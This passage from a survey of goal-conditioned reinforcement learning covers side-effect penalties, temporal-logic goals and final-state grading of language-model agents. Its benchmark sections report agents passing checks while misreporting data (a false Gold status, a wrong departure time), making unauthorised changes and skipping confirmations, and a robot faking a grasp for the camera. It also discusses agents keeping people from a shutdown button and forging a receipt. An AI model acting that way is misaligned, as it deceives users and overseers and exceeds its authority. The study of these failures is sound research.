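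Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli scaled attainable utility preservation (AUP) up to SafeLife, a game with billions of states, in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). They used a single auxiliary reward, produced by a network that had learned to compress each view of the game into one number. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end with those that would have been there if the agent had never acted.

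In the easiest building task, AUP caused 28% as many side effects as PPO, a standard algorithm trained without a penalty. With more green cells, the figure was 63%, and the agent also earned less reward. When the task was to remove red cells, AUP still caused three quarters as many side effects as PPO. Its best result came in the task with random events, where it caused 39% as many side effects and earned 11% more reward than PPO. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to help the agent learn.

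A cruder penalty on every cell that differed from the start preserved the green patterns better than AUP did in two of the tasks where little changed by itself, though the agent earned less reward. In the task with random events, that agent wandered and usually earned nothing. The evidence for AUP is therefore strongest in changing environments, where a fixed final state is least useful as a goal. All these agents were tested on the levels they had trained on. A high enough λ also made the AUP agent stop moving.

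Few studies from 2025 and 2026 seem to have tested such penalties in larger environments. Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen (2025), in *Focused Skill Discovery*, train reusable behaviours that each change chosen variables of the state and pay a penalty for changing the others. They report that these behaviours avoid side effects in later tasks whose goals cover only some of the variables. They define side effects as variables that differ between the first and last states, so a clock that has moved on counts, but a fire exit that the robot blocked for a while does not. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the stepwise baseline, but penalises only changes for the worse. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of the AUP penalty for language-model agents, but replace the auxiliary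 returns with scores from a group of overseers.

### Changes that people want

All general penalties of this kind discourage some changes that the owner would like. Shah and colleagues give the example of a toy train that stops unless someone replaces its battery. The robot is told only to go to a purple door, but its owner also wants the train to keep running. Relative reachability penalizes using up the battery, because it can't be replenished, so the robot doesn't put it in the train and the train stops.

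Their alternative treats the room as evidence, because the present state of a room people have been living in already reflects what they want. Suppose half of the routes Alice might take across the room pass through the vase. If she didn't care about the vase, it would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving ten crossings, whereas it would almost certainly survive if she did. An intact vase is therefore strong evidence that she cares about it. The carpet provides no such evidence, since it would look the same whether or not she cared about it.

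The algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, assumes a reward θ · f(s), where f lists features of the state and θ their weights. It looks for the θ that makes the observed state most probable, adding up over all the histories that could have led there:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history ending in s₀ | θ)

The program then adds the inferred reward to the one that Alice specified. In the battery test, the robot found one battery gone and the train running, inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, and delivered the other battery. When the specified reward was zero and the room held a basket with two apples, the robot went on picking apples.

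Krakovna and colleagues expected this method to cause interference in changing environments, since it relies on the starting state. It didn't in the test with the moving train, because no preference about the train's position helped explain what the robot saw, so the algorithm gave position no weight. But Shah and colleagues had supplied the features by hand, along with a full model of how the room works. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) relaxed those requirements by training networks to simulate backwards from the observed state, and recovered fairly good behaviour for simulated robots from a few states. It acknowledges that such information can't fully replace other supervision.

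In another of Shah and colleagues' rooms, the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. Finding it unbroken was therefore no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot walked through it on the way to the door. A robot using relative reachability, which ignores what Alice did, left the vase intact.

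## Preferences about the order and manner of reaching a goal

A household robot can leave every vase intact and still do a job in a way its owner dislikes. It may do things in the wrong *order*, handling the food first and washing its gripper afterwards. The owner may want *repetition*, such as checks of the kitchen and the cellar all night rather than one visit to each. The owner may also care about the *manner* of a movement, such as closing the nursery door quietly, or about *provenance*, such as whether the milk in the fridge came from the shop or from the neighbour's doorstep.

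In each case, a good trajectory and a bad one can end in the same state, so a goal state can't distinguish them, just as it couldn't favour the detour past the camera. Order and repetition can be expressed in a formal language that is older than most of reinforcement learning. Much of provenance can be too, because it is a matter of order, but manner is hard to express in that language.

### Four operators

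Amir Pnueli proposed *linear temporal logic* (LTL) in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. Its formulas consist of *propositions*, which are true or false at each step, such as "the gripper is clean". A *labelling function* L takes a state and returns the propositions that are true in it. Formulas combine propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and four temporal operators:

| Operator | Name | True now if |
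|---|---|---|
| X p | Next | p is true at the next step |
| F p | Eventually | p is true now or at some later step |
| G p | Always | p is true now and at every later step |
| p U q | Until | q is true now or later, and p is true at every step before that |

The rule about washing is then ¬food U clean, which means the robot doesn't touch food until its gripper is clean. The night patrol is G F kitchen ∧ G F cellar, which means the robot will always visit each room again. For the milk, the owner can write ¬milk U paid, which means the robot doesn't hold the milk until it has paid. This still requires a reliable test for "paid", and the formula would also be true if the robot paid with someone else's money.

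Writing an ambiguous English instruction as a formula requires choosing one meaning. "Visit A, then B" could be written as F(A ∧ F B), which allows a visit to B before A as long as B is visited again after A, or as (¬B U A) ∧ F B, which forbids visiting B before A.

### Turning a sequence into a goal

Suppose the block on the table must cross the barcode scanner (A) and then reach the mark (B), without touching the wet varnish (C) on the way. As a formula, this is

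¬C U (A ∧ (¬C U B))

Standard algorithms convert such a formula into a *finite automaton*, a machine with a few memory states and a rule δ for moving between them. This one needs four, and starts in q₀:

| Memory state | Block at A | Block at B | Block at C | Block elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₀: not yet scanned | q₁ | q₀ | q₃ | q₀ |
| q₁: scanned | q₁ | q₂ | q₃ | q₁ |
| q₂: finished | q₂ | q₂ | q₂ | q₂ |
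| q₃: spoiled | q₃ | q₃ | q₃ | q₃ |

The finished state q₂ is the *accepting* state. Attaching the memory to the environment makes the agent's state the pair (s, q). After each action, the physics determines s′ and the table determines q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), so the new pair depends only on the old pair and the action. Computer scientists call the enlarged environment the *product* of the environment and the automaton.

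If φ(s, q) = q, the whole task is the ordinary goal q₂. A policy on the pairs (s, q) can push the block towards the scanner in q₀ and towards the mark in q₁, even from the same spot on the table. The scan bit and the varnish flag were small, hand-made versions of this construction. A table with 1,000 positions has 4,000 pairs, but nobody has to list them, because a program can update q while the agent moves, as Jackermeier and Abate (2024) point out in *DeepLTL*.

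The conversion works because the formula's truth value is fixed once the block arrives. If the owner wanted the block to stay out of the varnish forever, the state could still change from q₂ to q₃ at any later time, so reaching q₂ once would not show that the requirement had been met.

### Replaying a step with a different memory

Hindsight relabelling also works with the pairs. A block that crosses the scanner and stops at (12, 9) has achieved the goal "(12, 9), in memory state q₁". The automaton also allows a second kind of substitution, where the program changes the memory instead of the goal.

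Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues introduced the *reward machine* in 2018. It is an automaton whose transitions carry rewards, so the automaton above becomes a reward machine if moving from q₁ to q₂ gives a reward of 1 and every other transition gives 0. Their method trains the agent on *counterfactual experience*. For each recorded step from s to s′, the program takes every memory state q, looks up the next memory state under δ and the reward for that transition, and stores the result as if it had happened.

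Suppose the arm pushes the block to the mark in two steps and misses the scanner:

| Step | Block after the action | Memory in the real episode | Reward | Memory if already scanned | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bare table | q₀ → q₀ | 0 | q₁ → q₁ | 0 |
| 2 | The mark | q₀ → q₀ | 0 | q₁ → q₂ | 1 |

The real episode received no reward, but its copy is a successful example of the second half of the task. Counterfactual experience also solves a problem with the varnish flag, which left no examples with the flag at 0 after the first touch. The program can now replay the last step of the push, from (11, 8) to (12, 9), with the flag at 0.

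As before, the substitution is valid only if the replaced value doesn't affect the environment's dynamics. A bit that records a scan usually doesn't. But if the scanner also opened a gate in front of the mark, the agent would learn the wrong dynamics from a step recorded with the gate shut but relabeled as happening after a scan.

### Formulas for an agent that knows only goals

A reward machine describes one task, and a new formula normally means new training. Qiu, Mao and Zhu, in *Instructing Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Agents with Temporal Logic Objectives* (2023), avoid this by training an agent only to reach single goals and leaving the formula to a planner. Their main test world, ZoneEnv, is a walled floor with coloured zones in random places. Their method, GCRL-LTL, works in three steps:

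1. While the agent learns to reach zones, a second network learns V(s, g₁, g₂), an estimate of how well the agent gets from goal g₁ to goal g₂ in the present layout.
2. When a formula arrives, the program converts it into an automaton, treats the automaton as a map and gives each move between memory states the length −log V.
3. A shortest-path search finds a route to an accepting state, and the agent pursues the goals along that route one after another.

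Adding the logarithms of the values ranks routes the same way as multiplying the values, and with a discount factor close to 1, each value is roughly a chance of success. A route whose legs have values of 0.9 and 0.8 scores 0.72, so it beats one with values of 0.95 and 0.7, which scores 0.665. In one of the paper's examples, a simulated ant has to walk through a series of rooms. The formula allows eight routes, some of them blocked by obstacles, and the automaton alone does not rank one above another.

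Avoidance uses the same networks, although the agent never practises staying out of a zone. If its value for *reaching* a forbidden zone rises above 0.85, the agent must be very close to that zone, so the program mixes in an action that leads away.

Qiu and colleagues compared GCRL-LTL with LTL2Action, a 2021 method that feeds the whole formula into the policy and trains on random formulas. In ZoneEnv, LTL2Action succeeded on 93% of tasks like those in its training, and GCRL-LTL on 96%. When the task was to visit four zones in a row, LTL2Action succeeded 6% of the time and GCRL-LTL 93%. The comparison supports separating planning from movement, at least where the propositions are places the agent can go to. GCRL-LTL can't handle an outside signal, such as a doorbell that should change the plan, because the signal isn't a goal the agent can reach. It also doesn't detect impossible requests.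 When a formula required the robot to be in two zones at once, and the zones were close but didn't overlap, the robot shuttled between them.

### Longer views and shorter ones

An agent given one goal at a time can take an unnecessarily long route. For F(blue ∧ F green), which requires reaching blue and then green, an agent given only the blue goal goes to the nearest blue zone, even if a slightly more distant one is right beside the green zone. Jackermeier and Abate therefore give the policy the whole sequence. Each item specifies what the agent must make true next and what it must avoid until then. During training, the agent receives random sequences, starting with short ones, and earns 1 for completing a sequence and −1 for violating it. For a new formula, the program lists the sequences that would satisfy it and picks the one with the highest estimated value.

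DeepLTL succeeded 90% to 98% of the time on six complex formulas in ZoneEnv, compared with 85% to 89% for GCRL-LTL. The gain in speed was larger, with DeepLTL taking 23% to 42% fewer steps. In another environment, where several propositions can be true at once, DeepLTL always completed a task that GCRL-LTL never did.

*One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) returns to single subgoals and gets even better results. Its method, GenZ-LTL, treats avoidance as a hard constraint, with a critic that estimates the worst future violation. It also simplifies what the agent observes. Once the current subgoal is set, the agent only needs to distinguish the zones to reach from the zones to avoid, so the program merges the sensor readings for all forbidden colours into one. If a subgoal takes too long, the agent tries another.

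The comparison in ZoneEnv used four formulas from the DeepLTL experiments and four harder ones. It also included RAD-embeddings, a 2024 method that gives the policy a learned summary of the automaton.

| Method | What the policy receives | Success, earlier formulas | Success, harder formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | The whole formula | 57% | 12% |
| GCRL-LTL | One goal | 88% | 70% |
| RAD-embeddings | A summary of the automaton | 94% | 70% |
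| DeepLTL | A sequence of subgoals | 91% | 87% |
| GenZ-LTL | One subgoal, with what to avoid | 99% | 98% |

LTL2Action and RAD-embeddings, which process the whole task at once, lost the most on the harder formulas. Guo and colleagues attribute this to formulas and automata unlike those in training. But GCRL-LTL, which handles one goal at a time, also lost 18 points, while DeepLTL, which uses sequences, lost only 4, so handling one goal at a time doesn't by itself explain GenZ-LTL's results. DeepLTL was still faster than GenZ-LTL on the earlier formulas, taking about 220 steps compared with 255. GenZ-LTL's lead also depends partly on merging the sensor readings, which requires the sensors for all the colours to work in the same way, and on a real robot they may not.

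Two further papers also look beyond the current subgoal, but change how the policy reads each one. When four propositions can all be true together, many combinations may count as progress. DeepLTL lists them all, whereas Giuri, Jackermeier and Abate (2025), in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, use short logical formulas. For example, "a and not c" replaces a list of four combinations, and an agent that has learned about a and c separately has some chance of understanding it. They tested these formulas in a world based on chess. In a later paper with the same title, Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) add a mechanism that lets the policy look ahead to later subgoals while it works on the current one, and report clear improvements over earlier methods. All of these systems assume that somebody has supplied the labelling function.

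### Arriving in the wrong state

Looking ahead matters because a subgoal is usually a set of states, and the members of the set can have different futures. Jackermeier and colleagues give the example of a room that locks when the agent enters it. Suppose the agent needs A and then B. One place that counts as A is 5 steps away, in a room that locks. Another is 9 steps away, and B is 6 steps beyond it. With γ at 0.99:

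| Choice | Value for A alone | Value for A, then B |
|---|---|---|
| Room that locks | 0.951 | 0 |
| Open room | 0.914 | 0.860 |

An agent that sees only A goes into the locked room and can't get out to reach B. This happens because the task is split into subgoals. A policy trained on the full product would value the pair (locked room, q₁) at zero. GCRL-LTL's planner may also miss the problem, because its estimate for getting from A to B is an average over the states in which the agent has reached A. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that solving subgoals greedily can miss a solution that exists, and their time limit doesn't help an agent that is already locked in. The zones in ZoneEnv don't lock, so this failure probably had little chance to appear in their tests.

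The car that reached its waypoint at too sharp an angle to make the next turn had the same problem. Serris and colleagues address it by giving the policy both the current goal and the next one, with a reward for each. For hindsight relabeling, the program picks two states from later in the same episode and uses the earlier as the first goal and the later as the second. A recorded drive thus becomes an example of passing through one place in a way that let the car reach another. In a maze where a ball can pick up speed, the agent given one goal at a time reached its targets but bounced off the walls, while the agent given two goals was faster and steadier.

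Serris and colleagues also tried giving the policy the current goal and the final one. This should be better in principle, because it takes the whole route into account, but the policy learned more slowly. The value of distant goals has to propagate back through many more steps, and there are many more possible combinations of goals. Using the current and next goals is a compromise, and they expect it to fail where the way the agent reaches one goal suits the next but rules out the one after that. The map of waypoints was also drawn by hand.

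### What no algorithm can promise

The automaton for the night patrol, G F kitchen ∧ G F cellar, enters its accepting state each time the robot completes a round, and then starts again. It is a *Büchi automaton*, which accepts a trajectory only if the trajectory reaches an accepting state infinitely often, not just once. No finite record can show that the formula is true, because a robot that has made a thousand rounds may stand still from then on.

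Experiments therefore count how often an agent visits accepting states. Guo and colleagues ran episodes ten times as long as those in training. On one ZoneEnv task, GenZ-LTL averaged 55 visits and entered a forbidden zone in 7% of runs, compared with 30 visits and 39% of runs for DeepLTL.

Paying 1 for each visit also creates an incentive that the formula doesn't contain, since an agent can collect many visits and then break a rule. Jackermeier and Abate adapt a theorem that limits the damage when only visits, and not the steps between them, reduce later rewards. The loss in the probability of satisfying the formula is then at most

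2 · log(1/γ) · O

where O is the largest number of visits that any policy can expect on trajectories that violate the formula. With γ at 0.99 and O at 10, the bound is about 0.20, which is a lot to lose. A γ closer to 1 tightens it. In their experiments they discount every step anyway, because they want speed, and accept that the agent may give up some reliability for it.

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves a more basic limit. Only LTL formulas whose truth is settled within a fixed number of steps allow a guarantee that the agent will probably find a nearly optimal policy after a number of trials that can be set in advance from the size of the environment and the accuracy required.

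Even "eventually reach the goal" fails this test. Suppose one of two buttons opens a door with probability p at each press, and the other never does. An agent that keeps pressing the right button is certain to open the door eventually, however small p is. But if p is one in a million, the agent needs about a million presses to tell the buttons apart, even though the environment has only a few states regardless of p. A deadline of 50 steps removes the difficulty only because the choice of button then makes almost no difference, since even the right one would open the door in only about one in 20,000 episodes. Ordinary goal-conditioned agents avoid the theorem in the same way, through their discount factors and episode lengths.

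Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, study how to translate LTL into rewards without knowing the environment's probabilities. They show that certain kinds of translation can't exist, and that no algorithm can give a guarantee like the one above for safety formulas. The delivery robot's wet ramp illustrates the difficulty. If the risk of sliding into the ditch is 10%, the robot takes the safe route only if γ exceeds 0.993, and if the risk is 0.1%, γ must exceed 0.99993. Whatever γ the designer picks in advance, at some smaller risk the discounted reward favours the ramp while the formula "eventually reach the bay" favours the long way round.

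### Gently, quietly, politely

A designer can turn "close the door quietly" into a formula by choosing a limit, say G ¬(louder than 40 decibels). The formula is either true or false, so closing the door at 39 decibels counts the same as closing it silently, and a single click at 41 decibels counts the same as a slam. Politeness is harder to write as a formula because it has no standard measure on which to set a limit. Manner is often easier to recognise than to define, so researchers usually learn it from comparisons of trajectories.

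Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, show people two short clips of an agent's behaviour and ask which is better. A network r̂ gives each step a score, and the model assumes that

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the total scores of the clips. If people prefer a gentle push to a rough one four times out of five, training moves the difference between the totals towards log 4 ≈ 1.39. The agent then learns from r̂ as from any other reward. With about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, they taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which nobody had a ready-made formula.

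Human comparisons supply information about how the goal was reached, which the goal label lacks. A person can compare two pushes that end at (12, 9) and prefer the one that kept the block away from the table's edge. The score learned from these comparisons also works with hindsight relabelling because it doesn't depend on the goal, so it stays the same when the program swaps one goal for another.

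But r̂ adds up scores for single steps, so it suits preferences about manner but is a poor fit for order. A preference for washing before cooking still requires the same memory in the state. Somebody must also decide how much gentleness matters relative to moving the block, because an arm that never moves is perfectly gentle. If people compare only clips that end in the same state, they won't confuse manner with success, but their answers will contain no information about that trade-off.

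People can also only judge what they see. OpenAI reported in a post about this work that a simulated robot learned to put its hand between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object.

### End states and whole histories

The distinction between outcomes and histories also matters in the debate over whether advanced AI systems would let people correct them or switch them off, a property known as *corrigibility*. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021), Steven Byrnes considers an agent that cares only about states of the world in the distant future. Such an agent has reason to resist being switched off, since it can usually do more to bring about the future it prefers while it is running. Byrnes expects capable agents to need some preferences about future states, because they accomplish difficult things by planning towards outcomes. But he argues that they could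 have other preferences too, such as a preference for people to remain in control throughout.

*Coherence arguments* are an obstacle to this proposal if they show that a rational agent must care only about outcomes. In a typical example, a traveller prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Francisco to San Jose and San Jose to Berkeley, and so keeps paying for taxis in a circle. Rohin Shah's essay *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) replies that the underlying theorems allow utilities over whole histories of the universe. A robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to histories in which it twitches at every step and 0 to all others. Likewise, the traveller has wasted money only if the rides themselves were worth nothing to them.

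Shah's point removes the obstacle, but it doesn't identify a history worth preferring. For example, the formula G(pressed → X off) requires the agent to be off one step after anyone presses the button, but an agent can satisfy it by keeping people away from the button. Requiring that people remain in control would rule this out, but nobody has a labelling function for that condition.

The distinction between preferences over histories and preferences over end states disappears if the state includes a complete log of everything that has happened. Every history then ends in a different state, so a utility over histories is also a utility over end states. (The log can also include the reward collected so far.) But any behaviour is then consistent with caring only about end states, so that description can't support the prediction that the agent will resist being switched off. The best end state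 may be one whose log shows that the agent switched off when asked. Byrnes's warning applies to agents whose goals leave the log out, so the disagreement is about φ, the choice of which features of a state the goal refers to.

A complete log is also useless for learning, because no log occurs twice and the agent would never practise the same goal again. The agent needs a short summary, such as the four memory states for the block, and a person has to decide what goes into it. Where the summary is kept affects how the agent can change it. The training program updates an automaton, so the agent can change that memory only by changing what the labelling function detects. A receipt in a drawer or a line in a file is part of the agent's environment, so the agent can alter it directly. If the goal is a full fridge and a receipt, the robot can reach it by paying for the milk or by forging the receipt.

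## What final-state checks miss in software agents

A language model that answers a shop's customers or files expenses can also reach the right end state in the wrong way. Such agents aren't goal-conditioned in the narrow sense, because they receive an instruction in ordinary language rather than a goal state. But evaluators often grade them by comparing the final state of a database, file system or application with a target and recording a pass or a fail. That comparison is a goal test, and some developers also use it to choose which runs to train on.

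### Grading one return

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents as customer-service staff for a shop and an airline. The agent has a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database, and a second language model plays the customer. In one task the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. The policy allows only one return or exchange per order, and she prefers whichever saves more money. She also wants to know both amounts. The return saves $54.04 and the exchange saves $41.64, so the agent should return the bottle.

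When the conversation ends, a program makes two checks:

1. The database must be identical to the one that results from the annotated solution, which is a single return of the bottle to a particular credit card.
2. The agent's messages must contain the strings "54.04" and "41.64".

In the notation from the robot arm example, φ returns the whole database and the tolerance is zero. Such an exact test works here because only the agent changes the shop's database, whereas it was useless in the living room example. It catches a stray refund or a wrongly cancelled order, which a narrower φ would miss.

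A final-state check can't detect anything that leaves the database as it should be. The policy requires the customer's confirmation before a return, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent which skips it can still get full marks. An agent could attach the two amounts to the wrong options and still pass, because the program only looks for the numbers. It could read another customer's records, or promise a refund by tomorrow. It could also change Davis's address to someone else's, notice the mistake and change it back, though in a real shop a parcel might have gone to the wrong house in the meantime.

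### Grading the successes again

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran three models on τ-bench, four times per task. They then had GPT-5 read each transcript alongside the policy and the annotated solution, and judge whether the agent met six conditions. The agent had to obey the policy, describe it correctly, report data correctly, do what it claimed to have done, respect the customer's wishes and answer the customer's questions. They call a run a *corrupt success* if it passes the benchmark's own check but fails any of the six conditions.

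| Model | Shop: original check | Shop: with six conditions | Airline: original check | Airline: with six conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the domain. Under the stricter grading, Kimi overtook Mistral on shop tasks, and the share of those tasks that GPT-5 completed on all four attempts fell from 58% to 24%.

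Some of these failures would matter a lot to a customer or an employer. In one run, a passenger with a delayed flight falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up her account, which listed her as a regular member, but transferred her to a human colleague and wrote in the transfer note that she was Gold. The correct outcome was an unchanged database, so the run passed. In another, Kimi moved a passenger to the right flights but told him that one left at 5 pm, when it left at 11 pm. The system then rejected the certificate he had asked to use, and Kimi switched to his gift card without asking. The annotated solution also used the gift card, so the database matched.

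Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs that the judge had flagged as corrupt and confirmed 124 of them. They didn't do the same for the runs it had cleared, so missed violations could push the true share of corrupt runs higher. The judge, GPT-5, also assessed its own transcripts along with other models', so the comparison between models calls for some caution.

Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) report an even higher share in *Willful Disobedience*. Their tool, AgentPex, uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and check each run against them. They applied it to 424 runs by three older models on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench that adds a telecom company. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned a perfect score in 58 runs but broke at least one rule in 48 of them (83%).

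Many of these breaches were trivial. The most common was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbid but which may not affect the customer. AgentPex also penalized an agent for telling a customer that her itinerary "now makes more sense", because the rules prohibit subjective comments. Other breaches were more serious, such as the seven instances in which o4-mini changed an account without first verifying the customer's identity. A figure like 83% combines both kinds of breach, so it is a poor measure of how much harm the original check missed.

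### Changes that are still there at the end

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) checks agents with a program instead of a language-model judge. Each of its 201 email, calendar and support-ticket tasks comes with a list of permitted changes. The program replays every change the agent made, tests the final state against the goal, and separately reports any change that isn't on the list. Across eleven models, 12.8% of the runs that met the goal included an unauthorised change.

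That figure includes 45 tasks in which the request is ambiguous, for instance because two emails match the description, and the agent is supposed to ask before it does anything. These tasks have no goal conditions, so every run counts as having met the goal. In the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change, which seems the fairer estimate of what a goal test would miss.

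The rate of unauthorised changes varied widely between models. Success rate alone would give no reason to prefer DeepSeek V3.2 or GPT-5.4, since both met the goal in about 88% of runs, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 24% of its runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

Suppose a user asks an agent to reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the agent also comments on the internal ticket for that outage. The run passes because the goal conditions cover only the reply. A comparison of the whole final state, like the one in τ-bench, would find the comment, so the fault is in φ, which leaves out the ticket. But even a complete comparison of databases could not reveal the false departure time that Kimi gave. False statements about data or policy made up about 65% of the errors that Cao and colleagues counted in Kimi's corrupt airline runs, and about 55% in Mistral's.

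*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) provides evidence that a complete comparison catches most forbidden changes. It counts only violations of policy clauses that a program can check. In two batches of runs on τ²-bench's airline tasks, 1 of 152 successful runs and 10 of 189 contained such a violation. According to the paper, few successful runs contain violations because a forbidden change usually leaves the database in the wrong state, so the run fails anyway. This result doesn't hold for every agent. Another model, gemma-4-26B, broke a clause in 17 of its 98 successful runs.

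On closely related benchmarks, estimates of the share of successful runs in which the agent broke a rule range from under 1% to 83%. Much of the spread probably comes from the choice of rules. An exact end-state check does well when the rules cover only forbidden database changes, but badly when they also cover what the agent told the customer.

### What newer benchmarks inspect

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) gives agents 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim from receipts spread across email and bank records. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The benchmark still scores the final state, using an average of 27 checkpoints per task in no fixed order.

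For some tasks, it also runs separate safety checks for planted fake passwords in files the agent has published, damaged documents, a disk left nearly full and background programs left running. Most of these checks examine what the agent left behind, so they widen φ but are still end-state tests. The results go into a safety report, not the task score.

OSWorld 2.0 also examines the recorded actions of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In about a third of 216 runs, the agent bypassed the interface a user would see, for example by forcibly closing a program. Some users would consider that a breach and others a sensible shortcut, and the final state doesn't determine which it was.

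Other recent benchmarks vary. According to a comparison in *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), the tests in AppWorld, a 2024 suite, look for unintended changes as well as completion, while the paper's own new suite requires an exact match with the final database and nothing more. *CXBench* (2026), which covers regulated customer service, gives each run one verdict on the outcome and another on the process, and a run must pass both. *AutoOntologyBench* (2026) reports ordinary success S beside a stricter score:

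valid success = S · 1[ν = 0]

Here ν is the number of forbidden changes that took effect during the run. Like the varnish flag, ν adds memory to the state, so the stricter score is still a goal test. Undoing a forbidden change doesn't lower ν, so the count includes changes that no longer appear in the final database.

Such a count depends on a list of forbidden changes. However, *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out that a checklist written before the task can't include every unrequested thing an agent might do, such as adding an extra item to a shopping cart. Its verifier therefore checks the whole recorded run a second time for such actions.

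### The case for checking the end state

Yao and colleagues chose their check deliberately. Writing a task with only one acceptable outcome is slow, but a program can then grade any number of runs at almost no cost, and nobody can dispute whether two databases are identical. AgentPex needs about nine language model calls and over two minutes per run. This is affordable at roughly two cents a run, but AgentPex may score the same run differently a second time, and Sharma and colleagues didn't test for this.

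An end-state check also has the advantage of leaving the agent free to choose its own steps. Grading the steps can limit that freedom. *AgentLens* (2026) scores programming agents partly by how closely their steps follow known good solutions, so an agent that finds a better fix by an unfamiliar route could lose marks.

This freedom extends only to new routes, however, so an agent that reaches a good state the designer didn't foresee will fail. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma et al., 2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. In 16 the agent had done the task, and in 7 the task was broken. The original OSWorld's state checks had rejected valid solutions in 8 of 57 runs, while WorkArena's, which inspect particular fields in business records, made no detectable mistake in 24. The audit sampled only failures, so it can't show how many passes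 were undeserved.

Cao and colleagues found a case in which the same kind of mistake nearly had the opposite effect. A customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel her ticket, which the airline's policy didn't allow. GPT-5 correctly refused and later offered her a new flight, which the policy did allow. She accepted, but the program playing the customer ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could book the flight. The database was unchanged, so the run passed. If the agent had made the booking, the run would have failed.

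Procedural graders make their own mistakes. The false alarms that Cao and colleagues found include one where the judge mistook an agent's explicit refusal for an approval and another where it treated a correct transfer to a human as a violation. AgentPex can put the same instruction under two headings and penalise a single mistake twice. Even the program in *Task Success Is Not Enough* depends on a debatable list. A considerate human assistant might well have added that comment to the internal ticket. When three people reviewed a sample of the program's verdicts, they reached a clear majority on 78 and agreed with the program on 72 of those, but they couldn't settle some of the others.

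### Training on runs that pass

These mistakes matter more when developers use the grades to train an agent. A common method is to collect an agent's runs, keep the ones that pass and train the agent to imitate them. If a passing run skipped a confirmation, the agent learns to skip it too.

*Policy-Verified Self-Training* shows how much this depends on the task. On the airline tasks, discarding successful runs that broke the policy would change little, because so few did. On AgentDojo, another benchmark, 71 of the 570 successful runs collected for training contained a violation. In 26 of those, the forbidden action was the change the user had requested, so the agent could hardly have met the goal without breaking the policy. Filtering out such runs leaves the agent with no successful example to imitate, and a person has to decide whether the goal or the policy should take priority.

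## Objectives that no state completes

When an agent finishes processing a product return or an expense claim, a program can check the final state, even if that check misses how the agent got there. Other jobs have no finishing point. A farmer wants as many apples as possible, a pharmacist wants the vaccine fridge to stay cold, a surveyor wants a robot to look everywhere in a building, and some researchers want an agent that keeps learning new skills indefinitely. A goal state describes all four objectives poorly, for different reasons.

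### As much as possible

Suppose a robot has an hour to pick apples. It can stop once it has 30, or it can keep picking the low branches, which yields 50. It can also climb a ladder to the upper branches. That yields 70 apples four times in ten, but otherwise the ladder jams and the robot gets only 20.

| Policy | Average yield | Chance of at least 30 | Chance of at least 60 | Chance of at least 100 |
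|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at 30 | 30 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep picking the low branches | 50 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Climb the ladder | 40 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

A farmer who wants the highest average yield would choose the low branches. With a target of 30, stopping and carrying on score the same, so the slightest cost of effort, such as battery use, makes the robot stop. A target of 60 makes the ladder the best choice, although it yields fewer apples on average. With a target of 100, all three policies score zero and the objective no longer favours any of them. The trained network still outputs an action at every step, but that action depends on its initial weights and on whatever it has learned about other goals. The robot might pick apples sensibly or wander about. A target of 50 would work, but the farmer would have to know the best safe yield in advance, and it changes from tree to tree. (A target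 for total reward has the same problem.)

An unreachable target can still guide the robot if the reward measures distance from it. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch et al., 2020) lists such rewards alongside all-or-nothing goal tests. If the robot loses a point for each apple short of 100, the three policies average −70, −50 and −60, which ranks them by average yield. But a target of 200 would give the same ranking, so the number no longer matters and the robot is maximising its yield.

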